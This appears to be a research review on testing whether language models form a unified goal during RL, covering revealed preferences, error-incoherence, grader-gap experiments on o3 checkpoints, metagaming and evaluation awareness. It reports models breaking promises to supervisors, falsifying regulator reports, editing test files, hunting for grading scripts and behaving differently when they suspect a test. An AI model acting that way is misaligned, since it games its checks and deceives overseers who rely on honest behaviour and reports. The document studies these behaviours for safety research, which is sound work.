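Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared stated and revealed preferences on the same medical decisions. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. From the answers they inferred how heavily the model weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The inferred weights matched 61 to 82 per cent of decisions across four model configurations, while the weights the models reported matched 24 to 60 per cent.

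Part of that advantage arises because the researchers fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions they tested them against. Some models also deferred almost every time, a pattern that is easy to fit. For Llama 4 Scout, the advantage nearly disappeared. The inferred costs matched 61.3 per cent of its decisions, and the costs it reported for specific cases matched 60.4 per cent.

Yamin and colleagues also found that when they put a model's own earlier probability estimate into the prompt, its inferred costs changed substantially and it deferred less, even though the patient and the evidence were the same. A revealed preference that describes a model's choices under one presentation of a problem may therefore fail to describe them under another.

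Models' explanations are no substitute for this kind of inference. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products that differed on four attributes, such as safety and durability. A simple statistical fit to earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of new ones. But the attribute the model named as most important matched the one the fit identified only 61 per cent of the time.

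### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

If a model's ranking of outcomes reflects an objective that it pursues generally, the ranking should predict its behaviour in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in each of four subjects: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and was never below 0.889.

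The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote two versions of each text, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcome.

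Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

The models could have written better, since texts written with an added exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with texts written without one. Texts written when the prompt called the model "world-class" beat those written when it said "skilled" 61.2 per cent of the time. The models also responded to some promised outcomes. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written with no promised outcome.

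This is good evidence that a utility function can fit a model's choices precisely without describing what the model is trying to achieve. It does not show that the models lacked some other shared objective. For example, a model that wanted only to satisfy the user would write equally well whatever the sponsor funded, and better when the user asked for more effort. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, which would not affect a choice between imaginary outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

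### Competing values across training checkpoints

All the experiments so far compared finished models. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed how preferences changed over eight training runs, using a formula from psychology that describes how people balance honesty and kindness.

In each test, someone has made something, such as a cake, and asks a speaker for an opinion. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the model chooses which of eight phrases the speaker would say. A person who thinks a cake deserves one star might call it "not amazing", which is kinder than "terrible" but still informative. The formula gives each phrase *u* a total utility

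U(*u*) = ω₁U(informing) + ω₂U(kindness) + ω₃U(impression).

The first term measures how well a listener could infer the true opinion from the phrase, and the second measures how favorable an opinion the phrase would convey. The third measures how well the phrase shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights ω set how much each term counts. The probability of choosing *u* is proportional to exp(αU(*u*)), so a higher α means the model chooses the best phrase more reliably. The fit therefore estimates the model's priorities (ω) separately from how reliably it acts on them (α).

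The eight runs combined two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two sets of feedback and two training methods. The feedback came from either UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises following instructions and truthfulness, or Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were direct preference optimization and PPO, a common RL algorithm, which here used scores from a separate reward model.

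The largest shifts in the weights came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to informing the listener than Llama under both datasets and both methods. UltraFeedback raised that weight more than HH-RLHF, but neither dataset made the two models converge. The starting model therefore seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method.

Several features of the experiment could have exaggerated that difference. Each run made only one pass through the preference data, and the reward model used in PPO had been trained partly on both feedback datasets. The experiment also used only two starting models, both already instruction-trained, so their differences may not all come from pretraining. The timing result is more useful for planning a longer study, where checkpoints should be closest together at the start, as in pretraining.

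A change in the weights is not by itself evidence of unification. A model may become more honest about cakes without giving honesty the same priority when it reviews code. In a separate test of commercial models, Murthy and colleagues also found that instructions to be kind or informative shifted the weights more in models than in people, so the weights depend partly on the prompt. The training they studied used preferences about single responses, and agentic RL could have different effects.

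### Which version of the test would count

A test of stated or revealed preferences in one setting can show that a model's choices there are orderly, but a model with separate orderly habits for different settings would also pass. The best evidence of unification would come from fitting preferences in one setting, using them unchanged to predict choices in others, and repeating this cross-task test at successive checkpoints. Zhou and Ackerman tested transfer between tasks, but only in finished models. Murthy and colleagues followed models across checkpoints using one kind of task.

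Freedman and Toni's statistical fit could serve as a starting point. For each pair of possible actions, researchers would record how far the two differ in completing the user's task (*d*₁), pleasing the grader (*d*₂) and following the developer's rules (*d*₃). If *p* is the probability that the model takes the first action, the fit is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃.

The researchers would estimate the weights β from coding tasks and use them to predict how the model handles refunds and research summaries. The ratios between the weights matter most, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes only how consistently the model picks the option it prefers. The data should be actions taken during tasks rather than answers to questions about preferences, because models' descriptions of their own priorities are unreliable.

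A test for unification compares how well one shared set of weights predicts the model's choices with how well a separate set for each setting does. Suppose that, early in RL, separate weights predict 80 per cent of held-out choices and shared weights predict 65 per cent. If those figures later rise to 90 and 88, one set of priorities now describes nearly all the behaviour. If they rise to 90 and 66, the model has only become more predictable within each setting. The test should include some settings that training never rewarded, because a single grader can shape separate habits in similar ways, and these could be mistaken for one set of priorities.

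## Separating systematic errors from random ones

A model's mistakes are also evidence about its goals. An agent that fails a task because it is pursuing a different goal should fail in a similar way each time. If it fails because its habits conflict or it loses track of the task, repeated attempts may go wrong in different ways. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes.

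Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. It predicts that when a very capable AI misbehaves, most of the error will be variance. The evidence was a small survey in which five scientists ranked 60 organisms, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. In each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent, though the rankers disagreed widely about coherence.

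Some commenters on the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suspected that the people ranking entities by coherence had instead judged how easy each one was to describe. An oak tree seems coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. Another commenter pointed out that people kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink, however coherent the amoebas are. So even if the essay's hypothesis is true, a powerful AI could be incoherent and still do great harm.

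### Measuring the two parts

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by retraining a model several times. Here the model stayed fixed, and the variation came from the random choice of words in each answer and, in some tests, from different worked examples in the prompt.

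Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. For a set of questions *q*ᵢ, it is

Σ variance(*q*ᵢ) / Σ error(*q*ᵢ).

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its average behaviour is correct and all its error comes from variation around that average. The calculation requires a known right answer, because bias is measured as distance from that answer.

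Hägele and colleagues tested models on two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU. They also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that unit tests check automatically, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion weights. All were finished models, and none was newer than 2025. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On the two exams, it answered three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. Thirty samples gave stable averages over a whole benchmark, but not necessarily for a single question.

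### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. But models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain it.

To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, even though average accuracy was similar in the two groups. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain that result, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes error-incoherence, because the models themselves determined which attempts ran long. On some questions, a long argument may also be able to make several options plausible, while a short one can do so for only one option. When the researchers requested more reasoning through the models'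 settings, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. These results are compatible with the finding that larger models have more orderly preferences, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in chemistry.

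Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function had four variables and the form

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*),

which has its minimum at *b*. After training on 18,000 of the optimizer's paths, each network took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The researchers measured how far the average end point was from the minimum (bias) and how widely the end points were scattered (variance). Larger networks reduced both, but they reduced bias much faster, so their error-incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

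That conclusion is plausible for this task, but the experiment has little to do with goal unification. Every network learned from a single optimizer with a single objective, so there were no separate habits to merge. The smaller networks also missed the minimum because they could no longer follow the path, not because they pursued a different goal. The networks always produced their most likely output, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem.

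### Why a better model can look more incoherent

Suppose a model either passes a test (score 1) or fails it (score 0), and passes with probability *p*. Its average score is *p* and the target is 1, so

bias² = (1 − *p*)² and variance = *p*(1 − *p*).

These add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate. Dividing the variance by this total gives *p*, so error-incoherence on a single test equals the success rate.

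| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

The better model has less bias and less variance, but its remaining errors count as more incoherent. If a study followed one test through training, error-incoherence would rise simply because the model was improving.

This arithmetic applies exactly to a single unit test in SWE-bench. For a whole benchmark, error-incoherence is the average of the tests' success rates, weighted by their failure rates, so improvement can raise or lower it. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tests, error-incoherence is 0.18. If the model learns to pass the easier test every time and stays at 0.1 on the other, it falls to 0.10. Error-incoherence can also differ at the same average accuracy. It is 0.5 if the model passes each of two tests half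 the time, but 0 if it always passes one and always fails the other. Average accuracy alone would therefore not produce the result of the comparison between long and short attempts.

Multiple-choice questions are different because a model's wrong answers can be the same or different. On the Brier score, which applies squared error to every option, a model that picks the right letter in 10 per cent of attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.1 if all its wrong answers are the same letter and 0.4 if they are spread evenly over three.

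The main exam results in *The Hot Mess of AI* use another measure, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probability distributions. If every attempt gives a single letter, the formula works out at roughly

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *p*),

where *m* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. When the most common answer is the right one, *m* equals *p* and the result is close to 1, whether the model succeeds 70 or 95 per cent of the time. The large change comes earlier, when the right answer overtakes the most common wrong one.

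For Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the main results come from prompting the models for the probability of each option. A model that assigned the right option a probability of 70 per cent on every attempt would have no variance, so its error-incoherence would be 0, whereas a model that picked the right letter in 70 per cent of attempts would score close to 1. All these calculations assume that the answer key is correct. If it is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer appears completely biased.

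### What critics and authors dispute

The best-known criticism is a forum post by RobertM, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is random, but the total error is so small that the split between random and systematic error is almost no evidence about the model's goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would be less likely to persist over time or across copies of the model.

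The reply is reasonable if the tests capture the behaviour that matters, but a schemer would behave well during the tests. RobertM points out that such a model could look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers measure it. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer's failures are biased, since it consistently brings about an outcome nobody intended. However, that bias can appear only if the tests include situations where the model would stop cooperating.

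RobertM also objects that a broken model that always gives the same output counts as perfectly coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein accepts this. Working models also make consistent mistakes when they lack the ability to do a task. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether six models could follow tangled paths in an image and list coloured markers in order. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), an automatic text-matching check marked the answer wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model handled a hard question consistently. However, the researchers count only about 70 per cent of these as genuine consistent errors. They had also defined hard questions as those with few correct answers.

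Randomness can also serve a goal. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to vary one's moves unpredictably. Error-incoherence can also change without the model changing. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same on the Brier score, so error-incoherence fell.

David Johnston makes the best argument that the measure is still relevant to goals. He argues that a very capable system with the wrong objective would usually know which action served that objective best, and would have little reason to choose differently next time. Mostly random failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind, although Johnston calls the evidence from these experiments extremely weak. One of the paper's authors conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and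 suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

### Looking at where the errors lead

Agreement between tasks matters more for goal unification than consistency between attempts at the same task. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, show how much the two can differ. They described 9,191 attempts at software tasks by features such as length, errors and time spent searching, then calculated how each feature affected the predicted chance of success. An agent based on Llama 405B had an average similarity of 0.35 between attempts at the same task, but only 0.07 across all its attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.81 and 0.83.

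These are measures of working style, and an agent can pursue one goal in several styles. All the Llama agents ran in the same software framework, which may explain part of their difference from Claude. But the Llama result shows that repeating one task many times is a poor way to learn how an agent behaves across tasks.

A study of unification should therefore record which unintended outcome each failure produces. Suppose that following the developer's rules is the intended choice in three tasks from the earlier table of candidate goals: the payment program, the refund and the research summary. At an early checkpoint, the model follows the rules in 70 per cent of attempts at each task. The rest are split evenly between pleasing the grader and completing the user's task by forbidden means. At a later checkpoint, the model follows the rules in 90 per cent of attempts, and the rest all please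 the grader.

All the remaining errors now lead to the same unintended outcome in three unrelated tasks, which is the pattern a growing shared objective would produce. Error-incoherence would have to fall to detect this pattern, but on the Brier score it rises from 0.775 to 0.90, as if the errors had become more random.

Three tasks would not be enough to establish the pattern, because three separate habits could all favour the grader by chance. Researchers would need more tasks, since extra attempts at the same ones would not help.

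The tasks also have to include cases where what training rewards differs from what developers want. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests, but expect it to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, as the model's other errors shrink. A model that had learned to please its grader would therefore have had little opportunity to show it in their tests.

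Errors that lean in the same direction across tasks can still come from a shared weakness. A model that tends to stop early will leave work unfinished in every task, and one that loses track of its instructions may fall back on whatever the grader usually liked. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post, proposes testing for lost instructions by repeating the relevant ones just before the decision and seeing whether the model corrects itself. Nobody has yet reported trying this on these data. If the model still pleases the grader, and it can do the task properly when the grader rewards that, forgetfulness and inability become much less likely explanations.

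## Testing whether beliefs about reward come to govern behaviour during RL

A more direct test of whether a model works to please its grader is to change what it believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at four checkpoints of one large RL run. Their experiment, by a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is probably the most direct evidence so far on whether a candidate goal gains influence during training.

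The study measured reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without reward-seeking if its habits happen to score well. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grader. A model might hack through one narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without representing the grader.

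### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning to give the model a belief about what the grader prefers. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may take the statement for a test and act on a guess about what the testers want. The researchers had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where a certain claim is true, then fine-tuned the model under study to predict that text. After this training, the model tends to recall the claim and act on it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The documents described the grader's preferences but never showed an AI responding to them, because the model could have imitated the example.

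Most of the claims were about Python style choices that have no right answer. For example, a programmer can build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer loop, put text in single or double quotes, and catch errors or let the program stop.

Teaching a model what one party wants can also change what it believes others want, which makes its behaviour ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The team had this problem in early experiments with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents about a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote them.

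The researchers taught the model that the grader and a rival had conflicting preferences. When the rival was users, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy learned the reverse. Each side of the conflict got about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The other rivals were OpenAI's leadership and the EU, which served as a control because a model has little reason to think about EU law while coding.

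### Calculating the grader gap

A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure in its simplest form. If *R* is the share of answers that have some feature *f*, then

grader gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, rival wants the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, rival wants *f*).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 of 100 answers and the second in 30 of 100, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the rival's preference would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither preference would have a gap of zero.

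Gaps in percentage points understate a model's sensitivity when the rates are near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model nearly always writes comprehensions, the two copies might use them 99 and 90 per cent of the time, a gap of only 9 points. The main results therefore use log-odds, replacing each rate *p* with log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The log-odds gap in this example is 2.4, compared with 2.2 for the earlier pair of rates, so the model's sensitivity is about the same in both cases.

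### Checking the method on models with known aims

Before relying on the measure, the researchers tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader. The original model had leaned towards the grader on all four sets, and training had shifted this version towards users on each of them. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model, which is the main requirement for comparing checkpoints, than at establishing which party has the most influence.

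Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had internalized the training less deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to edit them had also made the models more broadly sensitive to the grader.

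### Results across the o3 run

The main experiment used checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a part of its training that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks, with about 300 attempts per set. In ten of the sets, the model wrote code during a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

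Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward against every rival, while gaps between the other parties stayed small and changed much less. Given the sampled answers, the probability that the late gap exceeded the early one rounded to 1.000 for all three pairs involving the grader and ranged from 0.62 to 0.98 for the other pairs. A general change in how the model responds to instructions or authority would probably have shifted the gaps in those other pairs too.

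The rise was uneven across the four original sets of tasks. The table gives the probability that the grader's advantage grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints.

| Tasks | Against users | Against OpenAI's leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise not to use a tool | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
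| Multi-step programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

The evidence is weak for the multi-step exercises, which is unfortunate because they resemble agentic work more than the short problems do. The researchers don't know why the evidence is weak. The models may think less about graders during these exercises, or they may fail to recall the documents.

These probabilities account for the limited number of answers, but not for variation between repeated fine-tunes or RL runs. In a separate check on a smaller model, five repeats of one fine-tune produced comprehensions in 82 to 86 per cent of answers. The narrow range is reassuring, but all five repeats used an earlier version of the recipe, and any two shared more than 80 per cent of their documents. The lack of a second RL run is a more serious limitation, both here and in the open checkpoint series.

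### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. In the test, the model can't finish its coding task without a certain editing tool. To get the access rights it needs, it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

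| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before fine-tuning as it did after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewards completion. Fine-tuning on the opposite documents made it keep its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. We would expect this if the model had previously assumed that its grader rewards completion.

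A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. These results matter more than those on quotation marks, because a model whose honesty depends on its grader may stop being honest when it believes it is not being graded. However, the documents described situations much like the tests, in which a rule blocks a task, so the model did not have to generalise its new belief very far.

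### Other explanations for the rise

A later checkpoint might just be better at using what it learned from the documents. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned it more often while working on tasks. On the ten added sets, in the 20 per cent of attempts with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint mentioned it about 1 per cent of the time and the late one 11 per cent.

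Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model's written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each rival. This check is less conclusive than it looks, because the filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten added sets. The gap also grew when they compared attempts with reasoning of similar length, and when they used percentage points instead of log-odds.

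More frequent recall may itself be part of the change the experiment was meant to measure. While coding, the models almost never mentioned the preferences of users, leadership or the EU, though they had learned these from equally long sets of documents. RL may have made this model think of its grader more often, which is one way the grader's wishes could come to govern its behaviour.

The version of the experiment that states the conflicting preferences in the prompt gave a result that is harder to explain. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint did not consistently do so by a wider margin. When the system or developer message stated the preferences, the early checkpoint favoured the grader over both users and leadership by the wider margin. When the user's message stated them, the late checkpoint had the wider margin over users (69 points, compared with 56 for the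 early checkpoint), and the two checkpoints had about the same margin over leadership.

The researchers conclude that the prompt version is unreliable because the later checkpoint is more likely to treat the prompt as a test. They also found that the later checkpoint is worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gap. Both explanations are plausible, and the researchers have direct evidence that the prompt version is fragile. Adding one line about a "subtle bug" changed the gap from positive to slightly negative in a newer model, GPT-5.5. But they also favour the document version because it matches their expectation that reward-seeking rises with RL, which is the hypothesis under test. They had to adjust the document method extensively before it worked reliably. A replication on a second RL run, with the recipe fixed in advance, would therefore be especially valuable,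 and Olmo 3's public checkpoints would allow one.

### What models write about graders and tests

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is thinking about its grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) did this for the same o3 run. Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to keep an aircraft log might consider whether a hidden program will score its entries. Evaluation awareness is the narrower thought that the current situation is a test.

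During the run, the share of alignment-test attempts in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the run included no alignment training. This share stayed at zero in capability tests, but metagaming, a broader category, rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the test with falsified reports metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning hardly changed in length.

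The model's metagaming also responded to incentives. In one test, it learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and its mentions of evaluation increased over training. When OpenAI reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, there was no such increase.

This is weaker evidence than the grader gap because a model can think about its grader without obeying it. In a test where the model tells a safety board its attitude to power, it considered more and more theories of what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. The two studies also cover the same run, so their agreement doesn't show that other runs would have similar results, though OpenAI mentions a similar rise in metagaming in newer runs.

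Written reasoning becomes even harder to interpret after alignment training. Between the end of the capabilities run and the release of o3, metagaming in the test with falsified reports fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have become honest for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its metagaming. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

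### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) could follow evaluation awareness from the beginning of pretraining because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from every stage. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and had a language model judge whether the checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested.

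At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2 per cent of the reasoning did. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after direct preference optimization, and rose again during RL. Over ten RL checkpoints of the 32B model, the rate grew by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on the set with the most realistic requests.

Much of the early pattern seems to come from the training data. The fine-tuning examples included answers written by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, and 21 per cent of its answers to safety-related prompts mentioned a possible test. In the preference-optimization data, 8 per cent of the preferred answers to the same prompts did so. Olmo 3 probably copied the habit during fine-tuning and partly lost it during preference optimization, much as it picked up the word "wait" before RL made the word more common. These datasets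 were for the 7B model, so they may not exactly match those used for the 32B checkpoints. The rise during RL has no such explanation yet, because Ai2 did not release the answers the model produced at that stage.

Bharadwaj and Kirk also asked whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Because requests that provoke suspicion are often ones the model would refuse anyway, they compared answers to the same request, some of which mentioned a test and some of which did not. RL seemed to widen the difference in refusals between the two groups, but the results varied so much between checkpoints that the trend is uncertain.

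Other findings are also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review, describes one study in which saying it was being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. In another, fine-tuning on documents about evaluation design made models score as safer even though they never said they were being tested. Behaviour can therefore change with a model's beliefs about testing even when its reasoning shows no sign of them.

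### Grader awareness in activations

Researchers may be able to find models' thoughts about graders in their activations, even when the models don't write those thoughts down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an early attempt. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's RL training and recorded activations at fifty random points in each. A trained network translated the activations into short English descriptions, and another model judged whether each description concerned a grader.

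In about 5 per cent of the episodes, the activations showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned one. Signs that the model was adapting its work to exploit the grader appeared in about 0.5 per cent. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. The 5 per cent is also an average over training, so it cannot show a trend.

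The system card reports that early in training, the model's written reasoning sometimes included guesses about what an unnamed grader would check, such as whether a social media post contained a certain hashtag. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final model. Such reasoning became more common during the o3 run, but that run included no safety training.

Anthropic tested whether evaluation awareness affects Opus 4.8's behaviour by steering the model away from three directions associated with that awareness in 200 test scenarios. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Most unrelated control directions had a similar but smaller effect, and steering at this strength made the model's output worse in general, so only part of the increase can be due to lower awareness.

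The corresponding findings for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are more direct evidence about change during training. Højmark and colleagues report in their summary that the model's activations distinguish environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not, and that both this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The model therefore seems to use this information during training, although the fall in reward could partly reflect general damage from steering. None of these results shows whose wishes the model would follow if those wishes conflicted.

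### One objective or a habit of guessing the grader

The o3 results rule out the simplest kind of patchwork, a model with only fixed habits such as writing comprehensions. Such a model would not change its behaviour on learning that its grader now prefers loops. The late checkpoint applied new, arbitrary facts about the grader to its coding style, promises and official reports, so something general must connect its beliefs about the grader to its actions.

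That connection could still be a habit. A journalist who joins a new newspaper looks up its style guide and follows it, without making the editor's approval the aim of everything. RL on tasks with automatic tests could similarly teach a model to recall what the grader rewards and then do it. The uneven results across tasks fit this account, and every task in the main experiment involved code. The documents also stated outright what the grader rewards, so the model needed only one step to get from belief to action.

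Some behaviour looks more like pursuing an objective. In tests meant to draw out reward-seeking, where both o3 checkpoints could run commands, they searched for grading scripts or rubrics in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, and the later checkpoint did so more often. The office agent that pursued high marks would do the same. But programmers also look through test files for ordinary reasons, and Højmark and colleagues warn that searching alone doesn't establish an intention to cheat.

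Researchers could separate the two accounts by varying whether a task looks like training independently of whether the model believes it will be graded. The documents could also explain that the grader never scores jobs whose ticket number begins with K, and researchers could then put such numbers on half the coding exercises and half the ordinary office tasks. If the model's objective is the grader's approval, the grader gap should disappear for every K ticket, even on exercises full of unit tests, and should be large for all other jobs, including the office tasks. If the model has a habit that RL-like surroundings trigger, the gap should stay large on the exercises and small on the office tasks, whatever the ticket number. A shift from the second pattern to the first over successive checkpoints would be good evidence of unification.

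The test would work only if the model believed the rule about tickets. A model might instead assume that anything resembling an exercise is graded, and its behaviour would then look like a habit. At each checkpoint, researchers would have to ask the model about particular jobs and check that it applies the rule.

Researchers should also use a belief that matters in many kinds of work. For example, the documents could describe a grader that rewards admitting uncertainty and users who prefer confident answers. Researchers could then measure the gap in code reviews, customer refunds and research summaries, including some kinds of task that RL never rewarded. The gaps should grow together if the model has a shared objective, but mainly in the kinds of task that RL rewarded if it has learned separate habits.

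A positive result would not show why the model wants the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or, like a schemer, seek approval to protect some other aim from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since models with either motive behave alike whenever a grader is present. The jobs with K tickets could provide a first clue, because a schemer that believed nobody was grading would have less reason to hide its other aim.

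## Measuring how localized goal-relevant computation is

The experiments with graders show that something inside a model connects its beliefs about the grader to its actions. They don't show which parts of the network make that connection, or whether the same parts make it in coding, customer service and research, as they should in a unified agent.

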